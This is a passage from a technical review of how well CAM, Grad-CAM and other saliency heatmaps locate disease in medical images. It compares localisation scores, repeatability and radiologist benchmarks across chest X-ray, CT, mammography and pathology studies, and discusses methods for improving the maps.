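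| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 | Both |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 | Neither |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 | Both |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 | Both |

Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Some results were very close. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and the input gradient failed by 0.011, although the standard deviations were about 0.11 and 0.05. Guided backpropagation passed only after the weights in the very first layer were randomised too. Arun and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis which found that this method partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's prediction.

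XRAI located disease best, but its maps also changed the least when all the network's learned weights were randomised, a clear failure on both diseases. A likely reason is that XRAI first divides the scan into regions, whose borders remain in the map even when the network is random.

XRAI's average precision was significantly higher with the trained network than with a random one, so training did affect which regions it highlighted. SmoothGrad and its integrated version did worse on this check, and for pneumonia they located the disease better with a random network than with the trained one.

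### Training the network twice

To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained a second InceptionV3 from a different random start. To test reproducibility, they used DenseNet-121, another standard convolutional network. The classifiers for each disease had similar AUCs, from 0.889 to 0.909 for pneumothorax and from 0.927 to 0.940 for pneumonia. The table shows how similar their heatmaps were for the same patient.

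| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two U-Nets or two RetinaNets | 0.976 | 0.802 |
| XRAI, two InceptionV3 networks | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| XRAI, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| SmoothGrad, two InceptionV3 networks | 0.176 | 0.270 |

XRAI was the most repeatable method, but this result needs to be read alongside the scrambling test, because a map that depends mainly on the scan is easily repeatable. On pneumothorax, XRAI's original map was more similar to the map from the scrambled network (0.814) than to the map from a second trained network (0.643).

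Low repeatability is also hard to interpret, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case two different heatmaps could both be right. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not agree. In a hospital, retraining a model could change a patient's heatmap without changing the diagnosis.

### A second group of radiologists

Saporta and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten findings on 668 radiographs of 500 patients, the test images of Stanford's CheXpert collection of chest radiographs. These outlines serve as the reference and are part of the CheXlocalize dataset. To provide a human benchmark, three other radiologists then independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

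The team tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally performed best, so they compared this combination with the three benchmark radiologists.

| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24% worse | 29% worse |
| Lung lesions | 76% worse | 66% worse |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

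Grad-CAM did better on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, and its IoU for consolidation was more than twice the radiologists'. Differences in how the two groups of radiologists drew their outlines may help explain this. Qiu found that the benchmark group's outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the reference outlines. A larger reference outline raises the IoU of a map that spreads too far and lowers that of a tight human outline. On hit rate, which ignores the extent of the marked area, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding.

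Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.355, compared with above 0.9 for the radiologists. These devices are often thin and cross large parts of the image, so they are hard to cover with a coarse map even though they are easy to notice.

These figures also come from an ensemble, which averages the heatmaps of several trained copies of the network. A single copy had a lower IoU on all ten findings and a lower hit rate on six, so running Grad-CAM on one network will probably give somewhat worse maps.

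Saporta and colleagues also found better localisation when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between its probability and the IoU. Some of this correlation may arise because they replaced the map with a blank one when the probability was below a cut-off, and a blank map scores zero whenever the disease is present. They analysed hit rates only where the model had detected the finding, and the relationship then held for four of the ten findings.

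### Arms and hands

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, repeated Arun and colleagues' four tests on radiographs of arms and hands. The abnormalities included fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Their 2023 conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms*, describes a test set of 1,276 images, half of them abnormal. Three specialist radiologists drew boxes on the abnormal images, and the reference was the set of pixels that a majority marked.

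| Test | Six heatmap methods | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation (average precision) | 0.438 to 0.590 | 0.816 |
| Repeatability (IoU) | 0.427 to 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility (IoU) | 0.250 to 0.502 | 0.613 |

XRAI again located abnormalities best, and no method met all four criteria. The localisation gap between the methods and the radiologists may be somewhat overstated, because the radiologists' boxes seem to have helped determine the reference. The repeatability gap is much smaller, as two radiologists agreed with each other only slightly better than heatmaps from two training runs of the network did under the most repeatable method.

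Five of the six methods passed the weight-scrambling test, including XRAI, which had failed it on both chest collections. Whether a method passes therefore seems to depend on the images, the network and how the maps are compared, so a pass in one study is weak evidence about another model.

### Newer tests on chest radiographs

The studies by Arun and colleagues and by Saporta and colleagues used networks from 2015 and 2016. Researchers have since moved towards vision transformers and large models trained on images and text. They have also begun to test models at hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

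In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ChestX-ray14. The two models classified almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837. The table gives Grad-CAM's hit rates at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two other sites.

| Test images | Marked findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
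|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (training hospital) | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

On the 520 Stanford findings that the benchmark radiologists had also marked, the radiologists' hit rate was 0.888, compared with 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 35% lower than the radiologists', about the same gap as in 2022. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because this network came from another hospital and was not an ensemble.

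The transformer did worse than DenseNet-121 even though its grid was finer, at 20 by 20 cells rather than 10 by 10. Grad-CAM may be part of the reason, because its maps for the transformer agreed poorly with those of two other methods, LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. Chapagai and colleagues did not try methods designed for transformers. Scrambling the final layer changed both networks' maps almost completely, so the transformer's maps depended on what it had learned, even though they highlighted the wrong place.

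DenseNet-121's localisation hit rate over all marked findings was lower in Hanoi than at the training hospital, even though its average classification AUC on the ten findings the team could compare rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The hit rate fell partly because the Hanoi images have boxes for findings such as pleural thickening, which the ChestX-ray14 boxes don't cover.

The link between confidence and localisation also depended on the network. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.687 for findings it classified as positive and 0.541 for all marked findings. The transformer's hit rates were 0.368 and 0.151, respectively.

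Qiu (2026) tested how much of a score a misplaced box could get. For each box drawn from a heatmap, Qiu made three control boxes of the same size: one shifted, one at a random position and one at the centre of the image. Qiu then compared the original with the highest-scoring control for each finding.

On ChestX-ray14, Qiu counted a box as correct if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the reference box. With DenseNet-121, CAM's accuracy averaged 49% over the eight findings, compared with 39% for the controls. Grad-CAM's averaged 55%, compared with 41% for its controls. A box in the wrong place could therefore get most of each score, though lucky hits are common under such a lenient rule.

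Qiu excluded enlarged hearts from the count because a central box was correct for every one. Across three networks, including the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny, CAM and Grad-CAM reliably beat their controls on only two to four of the other seven findings. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8% and its controls averaged 60.6%.

The radiologists in CheXlocalize beat their own controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that counted, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group's outlines served as the reference. At the low end, the radiologists are only slightly ahead of the heatmaps.

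The heatmaps' boxes were still much too large. With the threshold at half of each map's range, CAM's median box had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's, which limits its IoU to 0.17. Grad-CAM's median box had 2.8 times the area. The difference is probably due to negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to zero before normalisation. The four-cell network's CAM of (6, −2, 0, 2) becomes (1, 0, 0.25, 0.5) after normalisation, so two cells reach the threshold. If the −2 is first set to zero, the result is (1, 0, 0, 0.33), and only one cell reaches it.

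Other recent results range from very low to very high. *DD-CAM* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.263 for a new method on ChestX-ray14's boxes, 4.4 times Grad-CAM's, which puts Grad-CAM at about 0.06. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that drafts radiology reports. The region it attended to fell within the reference region in 90.2% of chest cases and 78.7% of musculoskeletal ones. Its heatmap also depends on the question, so for the same radiograph, a question about pneumothorax produces a different map from one about rib fractures.

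A 90% hit rate is close to the radiologists' 88.8% at Stanford, but the two were measured on different cases and with different rules for a hit. The hit rate also depends heavily on the mix of findings. Even the much older DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 96% for enlarged hearts at its training hospital.

### Breast, CT, retina and pathology

Many recent studies of other kinds of scan inspect heatmaps by eye. In mammography, the usual complaint is that the maps highlight normal anatomy. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) notes that they often mark dense breast tissue, which can also hide tumours. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to several models trained on images and text. The Grad-CAM maps often looked sharper than those from the paper's own method but contained many false positives, including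 bright tissue and the nipple, so sharpness doesn't reliably show that a map is in the right place.

A heatmap can also be blank when the network misses a cancer, which is when a radiologist most needs help. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) tested a ConvNeXt-Tiny network. When the network classified a cancer correctly, its maps highlighted areas next to the visible lesions. When it confidently classified a cancer as normal, Grad-CAM showed no relevant activation. This is expected from how the map is calculated, since there is nothing to highlight if the network finds no evidence of cancer.

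CT scans are three-dimensional, so a heatmap has to highlight the right slice before it can locate the lesion. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged that only 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet highlighted the correct slice, and that none pointed to the core of the lesion. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) measures localisation only at the level of slices, on CT scans of the lungs and abdominal organs. It uses only scan-level labels to train models, decide when to stop training and choose settings, and keeps the slice labels for scoring. This avoids the hidden use of location labels that inflates many other results.

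Published examples may make CT heatmaps look better than they are. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) tested Grad-CAM on several diseases in lung-screening scans. The maps for findings such as calcified coronary arteries and bronchiectasis (widened airways) were ambiguous, so the paper showed only the maps for nodules, to avoid misleading readers. It explained this choice, but other teams may leave out unclear maps without mentioning it.

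Heatmaps of the retina can depend on the choice of network. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) compared attention maps from several pretrained transformers on wide-angle photographs of the eye. A masked autoencoder trained on everyday photographs spread its attention almost evenly over the retina, while some others concentrated on the centre. The study did not score the maps against marked lesions, and a preference for the centre could simply reflect where disease usually occurs.

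Pathology slides are so large that software cuts them into thousands of patches. Models trained on one label per slide give each patch a score, and these scores form the heatmap. For *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed such heatmaps and confirmed that they broadly matched the tumour regions. TransMIL, an older transformer-based model, highlighted more of the background than the paper's own model did. The researchers present this only as qualitative evidence.

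*Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) sets out a stricter test that uses outlined tumours. A marked region counts as a hit if its highest-scoring patch lies inside a tumour. The final score averages the sensitivity, the share of tumours found, at seven permitted rates of false positives per slide:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{f \in F} \text{Sens}(f), \qquad F = \{\tfrac18, \tfrac14, \tfrac12, 1, 2, 4, 8\}$$

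A method can't do well on this score by marking everything, because it would exceed the permitted number of false positives.

### Size, shape and position

Saporta and colleagues measured how the geometry of a finding affects Grad-CAM. They fitted the smallest rectangle around each finding's outline. Elongation is the rectangle's long side divided by its short side, and irregularity is the share of the rectangle that the finding leaves empty. A round nodule has an elongation of 1 and an irregularity of 0.21. A thin crescent of air around a collapsed lung has high values for both.

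They then ran a separate regression for each feature, rescaled so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1.

| Feature | Change in IoU from lowest to highest value |
|---|---|
| Size | +0.57 |
| Elongation | −0.43 |
| Irregularity | −0.26 |

The number of separate areas had no clear effect. Each regression used only one feature, so the effects may overlap. For example, thin findings also tend to be small.

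Some of the effect of size comes from IoU itself. A box of the right size that is 2 cm too far to one side has an IoU of 13 / 17, or 0.76, for a heart 15 cm wide, but zero for a nodule 2 cm wide. The radiologists were also scored with IoU, however, and Grad-CAM's scores were further below theirs for small, elongated and irregular findings. The hit rate showed the same pattern.

Chapagai and colleagues' results for individual findings fit this account. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi. On a chest 35 cm wide, each of its cells covers 3.5 cm, while thickened pleura may be only a few millimetres deep. Cell size can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer's cells were half as wide, yet its peak never fell inside the box for a pneumothorax or an infiltration at the training hospital.

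Position can matter as much as size. An enlarged heart is always in about the same place, whereas nodules can appear almost anywhere in the lungs. In Qiu's test, Grad-CAM located only 13% of the nodules, or about ten of 79. But in each of three training runs, it located every nodule that the misplaced box did, plus seven to ten more.

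## Can better methods sharpen the heatmaps?

Newer methods often locate disease better than plain CAM or Grad-CAM, but many also mark more healthy tissue, need more computation or use some location labels. In the best-controlled comparisons on chest radiographs, the gains come from adding bounding boxes to the training data.

### Pooling guided by the map

Developers usually compute CAM after training, so the map has no influence on what the network learns. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Lesion Localization With Probabilistic-CAM Pooling*, let the map guide the pooling during training. For each disease, their method calculates a score for every cell and converts it into a value between 0 and 1. Pooling then takes a weighted average in which cells with higher values count for more. If $A_{ij}$ is the list of all feature-map values in one cell, $w$ the weights for the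 disease and $b$ its bias, then

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(w \cdot A_{ij} + b), \qquad x = \sum_{i,j} \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{k,l} p_{kl}}\, A_{ij}$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the sigmoid function. The pooled values $x$ pass through the same weights $w$ to give the class score, so the method, known as PCAM pooling, adds no parameters. The grid of $p_{ij}$ values serves as the heatmap.

In the four-cell network, the CAM of (6, −2, 0, 2) becomes a heatmap of (1.00, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88), and the class score is 3.0 instead of 1.5. If the feature maps were a tenth as strong, the heatmap would be (0.65, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55), whereas the usual normalisation would make the two CAMs look the same. Ye and colleagues keep only values above 0.9, which marks one cell in the first case and none in the second. They interpret the values as probabilities, but training uses only the score for the whole image, so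 a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such patches show disease.

The next table compares PCAM with Wang and colleagues' log-sum-exp pooling on the ChestX-ray14 boxes. A finding counts as located if at least one predicted box has an IoBB above 0.5.

| Finding | Located, log-sum-exp | Located, PCAM | False boxes, log-sum-exp | False boxes, PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 87.7% | 96.6% | 0.56 | 0.02 |
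| Pneumonia | 38.3% | 76.7% | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Infiltration | 42.3% | 76.4% | 0.66 | 1.81 |
| Effusion | 33.3% | 53.6% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Mass | 14.1% | 41.2% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Atelectasis | 28.3% | 35.0% | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Pneumothorax | 18.4% | 19.4% | 0.53 | 1.68 |
| Nodule | 1.3% | 7.6% | 0.62 | 1.23 |

PCAM located more cases of all eight findings, but produced more false boxes for six of them. It found six of the 79 nodules instead of one, with twice as many false boxes. For pneumothorax, the share of cases located rose by one percentage point, while false boxes tripled.

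Ye and colleagues noticed that PCAM tends to enlarge the marked region, especially around small lesions. The sigmoid probably contributes because it levels off at high scores. Cells with scores of 3 and 6 get values of 0.95 and 1.00, so they count almost equally, whereas log-sum-exp pooling at $r = 1$ would give the second cell 20 times the weight of the first.

Pooling may not explain the whole improvement. The log-sum-exp figures come from the 2017 paper, which used a different network, and the PCAM model also classified 13 of the 14 findings better. Ye and colleagues also trained their own network with log-sum-exp pooling, but used it only to produce example pictures.

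### Comparing one region with another

Radiologists compare the left lung with the right and look for asymmetries. Kim, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Visual Context by Comparison*, built a similar comparison into the network. Their attend-and-compare module computes two weighted averages of the cells, $K$ and $Q$, with weights that depend on the image. It then adds the difference to every cell:

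$$A'_{ij} = P \odot (A_{ij} + K - Q)$$

$P$ contains one factor per feature map and can scale some maps down. An extra loss term encourages $K$ and $Q$ to differ, but nothing requires them to come from opposite lungs.

The team tested the module on "emergency" pneumothorax, defined as a pneumothorax without a chest tube. To identify these cases, a network has to relate the collapsed lung to any tube, which may be far away in the image. The team measured performance with JAFROC, which is roughly the probability that a lesion gets a higher rating than the strongest false mark on a normal image, here multiplied by 100.

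| Network | JAFROC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.8 |
| With a non-local module, an earlier way to combine distant regions | 91.9 |
| With the new module, but without $Q$ | 93.6 |
| With the full module | 94.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving each cell information about the rest of the image. Subtracting $Q$, the step that makes the comparison, added only 0.6 points.

Kim and colleagues trained the maps using radiologists' outlines of the pneumothorax in 930 of the 1,510 emergency cases in the training data, so these results don't show what the module can do with image-level labels alone.

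### A system trained on Thai radiographs

Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, combined PCAM with the attend-and-compare module in Inspectra CXR version 5. They developed it on 874,858 chest radiographs from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, holding some out for testing. Software extracted the labels from radiology reports and radiologists corrected them, but they trained the network without marked locations. The network also has a decoder, whose layers enlarge the coarse feature maps and combine them with finer ones from earlier layers.

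The system classified very well, with an average AUC of 0.994 at Siriraj and 0.970 on images from 13 hospitals across Thailand. But with the thresholds chosen at Siriraj, average sensitivity fell from 92.4% there to 82.2% on the images from the 13 hospitals.

Radiologists outlined the findings in 4,549 cases to test the heatmaps.

| Finding | Lesion area covered | Highlighted area on the lesion | Lesions located | False marks per image |
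|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 44% | 62% | 89.2% | 1.23 |
| Mass | 63% | 57% | 84.4% | 0.21 |
| Nodule | 85% | 13% | 83.4% | 0.94 |
| Effusion | 67% | 40% | 80.3% | 0.16 |
| Atelectasis | 55% | 37% | 66.4% | 0.40 |
| Pneumothorax | 42% | 32% | 63.6% | 0.59 |
| Average | 59% | 40% | 77.9% | 0.58 |

Chamveha and colleagues describe a lesion as located if the IoU is at least 0.5, but this is hard to reconcile with the other columns for nodules. IoU can't exceed the share of the highlighted area that lies on the lesion. If 83% of nodules had an IoU of at least 0.5, that share would average at least 42%, but the reported average is 13%. The two columns must therefore use different highlighted areas or a looser rule for a match, so the 77.9% shouldn't be compared with other methods' results at an IoU of 0.5.

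The headline figure for agreement with radiologists, 94.7%, is also lenient, because it counts any overlap between the heatmap and a lesion.

| Heatmap compared with the outlined lesions | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped every lesion by more than 50% | 789 | 17% |
| Covered every lesion but also marked other areas | 2,767 | 61% |
| Missed some of the lesions | 753 | 17% |
| Did not overlap with any lesion | 240 | 5% |

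Five chest radiologists used the system for more than two months and gave it an average score of 89 out of 100 on a usability questionnaire. The questionnaire measures how easy software is to use, not whether its heatmaps are right.

Chamveha and colleagues did not test versions without PCAM, the comparison module or the decoder. The unusually large dataset and the corrected labels may have contributed as much as any of these.

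### Stronger backbones

The Medical Slice Transformer uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs, as its backbone, the part of the network that turns each slice of a CT or MRI scan into features. A second, much smaller transformer then combines the slices. Its attention shows which slices mattered, and DINOv2's attention shows which patches mattered within each slice. Multiplying the two gives a three-dimensional heatmap.

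For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 50 heatmaps per type of scan without knowing which model had produced them. The 3D ResNet's heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

| Scan | Right slice, 3D ResNet | Right slice, transformer | Lesion core, 3D ResNet | Lesion core, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
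| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

In total, the transformer's maps marked the right slice in 136 cases and the core of the lesion in 57. The improvement is too large to be just one rater's opinion, but its cause is unclear because the study changed both the network and the heatmap method. The 3D ResNet also classified torn knee cartilage poorly, with an AUC of 0.69 against the transformer's 0.85, so its poor maps for that task are unsurprising. Even the transformer's maps almost never marked the tear itself.

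The choice of backbone seems to matter. The maps looked less focused when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with a two-dimensional ResNet or with a version of DINOv2 that had register tokens, the extra slots that removed artefacts from attention maps in other work. Pretraining on photographs wasn't enough by itself, since the AUC on breast MRI fell from 0.94 to 0.62 when the team kept DINOv2's weights fixed.

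Other researchers pretrain directly on medical images. *DiRA* (Haghighi, Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on unlabelled radiographs to match different views of an image and restore distorted ones, while a second network tries to tell the restored images from the originals. After the first network was trained further on image-level labels, its Grad-CAM maps in the published examples fit the radiologists' boxes more tightly than maps from simpler pretraining. Classification on ChestX-ray14 improved by less than one point of AUC (out of 100), so a reader looking only at the classification results could easily have missed any gain in localisation.

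A newer backbone doesn't always produce a better heatmap. In Chapagai and colleagues' test on chest radiographs, Grad-CAM did much worse on a vision transformer than on the older DenseNet-121.

### Refining a rough map

Another approach keeps the rough map and adds a step to correct it. Hermoza and colleagues start with 395 candidate boxes spread over the radiograph. For each disease, their model adjusts the boxes, picks one, crops the image to it and passes the crop to a second classifier. If the crop doesn't show the disease, the second classifier tends to get the image-level label wrong, and training adjusts the choice of box. Finally, the model multiplies the ordinary heatmap by a confidence-weighted map of the candidate boxes.

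The training used no boxes, and the mean IoU on the ChestX-ray14 boxes was 0.257 for the heatmap alone, 0.272 for the candidate boxes and 0.285 for the combination. Almost half of the overall gain came from enlarged hearts. The IoU for nodules rose only from 0.080 to 0.092, and the IoU for pneumothorax fell slightly.

Self-training trains a segmentation network on cleaned-up heatmaps as if an expert had drawn them. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (Kumar, Dhamale and Sundaresan, 2026) applies this approach to brain scans in which different kinds of abnormal tissue lie side by side. One classifier learns only whether there is any lesion, which gives a fairly complete map of the abnormal area. A second classifier learns the types of tissue. Multiplying its maps by the first one confines them to the abnormal area, and extra terms in the loss discourage the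 types from overlapping. The method then cleans up the maps, assigns each pixel to at most one type and trains the segmentation network on the result.

For subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and the skull) on CT, the method had a Dice score of 0.704, which corresponds to an IoU of roughly 0.54. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. For the swelling around brain tumours, the 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and true boundaries was 29.56 mm. No other method in the comparison got below 40 mm, but an error of 3 cm is still large in a brain.

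Self-training can also reinforce mistakes. If the first map marks a common type of tissue and misses a rare one, the next network learns to do the same. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a weakness of earlier methods.

General segmentation models such as SAM can turn a rough heatmap into a crisp outline because they are trained to find the edges of any kind of object. But they don't identify which object is the disease, so if the heatmap peaks on a rib, they may accurately outline the rib. A lesion's edges can also be too faint for them to detect.

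### Locations from reports

Radiology reports often give rough locations, such as "opacity in the left lower lobe", which image-level labels leave out. Kim and colleagues cite a method that extracts these locations from the text and trains the classifier to predict them as an additional task.

A single word in the report can remove much of the ambiguity. If it places all of the disease on one side of the image, only three of the 15 ways to mark the disease on a four-cell grid remain. Half of the cells are then known to be free of disease, but its exact position and outline are still unknown.

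Models that match phrases to image regions use the wording directly. They represent the phrase as a list of numbers $t$ and each image patch as a list $v_{ij}$. Training on pairs of images and reports makes the lists similar when the text fits the image. The heatmap for a phrase is then the similarity at each position:

$$h_{ij} = \frac{v_{ij} \cdot t}{\lVert v_{ij} \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

This doesn't prevent shortcuts. If reports that mention a pneumothorax usually accompany images with a chest drain, the model can associate the word "pneumothorax" with the drain.

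The high localisation score of Harrison.Rad 1.5 doesn't show how much a model gains from the reports. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a similar model trained on the same images with plain labels, and neither model could be trained on boxes.

### Adding boxes to the training data

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, tested two ways of using boxes to improve Grad-CAM. The more direct one adds a penalty to the loss whenever the class activation map doesn't match the box. The other, box-guided evidence routing, trains a gate, which gives every cell of the last feature maps a value between 0 and 1:

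$$g_{ij} = \sigma(v \cdot A_{ij} + b), \qquad z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,A_{ij}$$

Training pushes the gate towards 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, and the classifier uses only the gated average $z$. The team computes Grad-CAM from the feature maps before the gate, so training never optimises the heatmap itself. The model needs boxes only during training.

The tests of both approaches used VinDr-CXR, which has bounding boxes for many findings, and a pneumonia collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). All models used DenseNet-121. The metric for box accuracy was MaxBoxAccV2, and the scores cover only images with disease.

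| Training | VinDr-CXR: box accuracy | VinDr-CXR: hit rate | RSNA: box accuracy | RSNA: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level labels only | 0.142 | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.411 |
| Boxes for the gate | 0.209 | 0.404 | 0.427 | 0.713 |
| Boxes for the map itself | 0.361 | 0.563 | 0.420 | 0.782 |

Both approaches clearly improved the maps without measurably reducing classification performance. Training the map directly worked much better on VinDr-CXR, but the two approaches had about the same box accuracy on the pneumonia images.

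In experiments on bird photographs, the gate raised box accuracy from 0.584 to 0.715. When the team trained the gate but let the classifier ignore it, accuracy still reached 0.683, so most of the improvement came from changes in the underlying features. Giving each image the box from a different photograph produced 0.619, which suggests that about a quarter of the gain came from learning where birds usually are. Training the map directly raised box accuracy to 0.769 but lowered classification accuracy by about one percentage point.

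The gate can also create a false improvement. With it, a Swin transformer's box accuracy rose from 0.280 to 0.896. Liang and colleagues then blocked the gradients that pass through the gate, which changes the heatmap but not the prediction. Accuracy fell to 0.256, which means Grad-CAM had mostly been reproducing the gate. In the same test, the DenseNet-121 models kept 94% of their gain on the pneumonia images and 78% on VinDr-CXR, so their improvements are more credible.

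Results on other scans were mixed. With an earlier version of the gate, box accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.060 on brain CT and from 0.008 to 0.029 on mammograms, but fell from 0.163 to 0.046 on MRI of the lower spine. Sharper maps also don't prove that a classifier uses the right evidence. Liang and colleagues built an example with pet photographs in which the classifier still depended on the background.

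### Has anything beaten CAM?

Many methods for photographs hide an object's most distinctive parts during training to try to make the classifier use more of the object. This is risky for small lesions. If the method hides the only nodule in a radiograph, the image keeps its positive label but no longer shows any disease.

In their benchmark, Choe and colleagues tried 30 settings each for CAM and its successors, using the same marked images to find good ones. The table also includes a simple segmentation network that they trained directly on those images.

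| Photographs | Images with marked locations | CAM | Best later method | Network trained on the marked images | Blob in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds of object | 10,000 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 48.9 |
| 200 species of bird | about 1,000 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 85.0 | 55.9 |
| 100 kinds of object | 2,500 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 46.7 |

(The first row shows MaxBoxAccV2 and the others show pixel-level average precision, each averaged over three networks.)

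No later method beat CAM on average over the three collections. Earlier papers had reported large gains, partly because they used different thresholds and networks, and often counted better classification as better localisation. The network trained on marked images needed only one marked image per class to beat CAM on two of the collections, and three per class on the other. The bird collection is an especially easy case, because one image for each of 200 species gives the network 200 examples of the same kind of object.

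The finding about later methods no longer holds for all photographs, since the transformer-based TS-CAM clearly beat CAM on birds in Murtaza and colleagues' comparison. The evidence is less clear for medical images. PCAM's lead over the 2017 results reflects several changes at once, and Hermoza and colleagues tuned their thresholds on the test boxes. SVD-Fusion CAM beat Grad-CAM on brain tumours with the same classifier, but the comparison covered only one collection.

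The finding about boxes has more support. Liang and colleagues' results on chest radiographs agree with it, and so do those of Arun and colleagues, who found that networks trained on outlines or boxes located disease better than every heatmap. However, neither team repeated Choe and colleagues' comparison, which used the same small set of boxes to tune one model and train another. Liang and colleagues found that 10% of the boxes, or 400 images, gave more than half of the full gain, but they tested this only on birds and only with the earlier version of the gate.

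### When to draw boxes

Weak labels make sense when a hospital has a large archive of reports but nobody has marked the findings on the images. They also suit teams that need a classifier anyway and want only a rough indication of where to look. Nobody could realistically draw boxes on all 874,858 Thai radiographs, and a team that extends a classifier to a new finding may have no boxes for it.

A team needs some marked locations to tell whether its heatmaps are any good. Chamveha and colleagues had radiologists outline findings in 4,549 cases just for testing, a number equal to about 0.5% of the images in the whole collection. A team in that position could train on a few hundred such cases and test on the rest. The results on photographs suggest that this could help more than a new pooling rule, and it would take little work to check on radiographs.

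Training a detector or segmentation network on marked locations is better when the main purpose is to find the lesion, for example to guide a biopsy or measure a tumour. Developers need examples of every finding the network should locate, preferably from several hospitals. But a detector doesn't explain a separate classifier's score. The two may respond to different parts of the same scan, and a correct box from the detector would then make the classifier's score look better founded than it is.

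## Does a heatmap on the lesion show that the model used the lesion?

A heatmap on the lesion does not by itself show that the model used the lesion. The map can cover a tumour even when the classifier relied on something else, and it can miss a tumour that the classifier did rely on. Comparing the map with a radiologist's box can't reveal either error. Changing the image and recording how the prediction responds can help, but the results depend heavily on how researchers change the image.

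### Four combinations of model and map

| | Heatmap covers the lesion | Heatmap misses the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Model relied on the lesion | Sound model, correct map | Sound model, wrong map |
| Model relied on something else | Faulty model, falsely reassuring map | Faulty model, which the map may expose |

("May", because a map can miss the lesion and also miss whatever the model did rely on.)

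A box score shows which column a case belongs to, but not which row. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation in their own results can come from a bad model, a bad heatmap method or both, and they consider it difficult or even impossible to tell which. Their "nightmare scenario" is a hospital rejecting a sound model because of a bad heatmap.

Let $r$ be the share of predictions that rely on the lesion, $a$ the hit rate for those predictions and $b$ the hit rate for the rest. The overall hit rate is

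$$h = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

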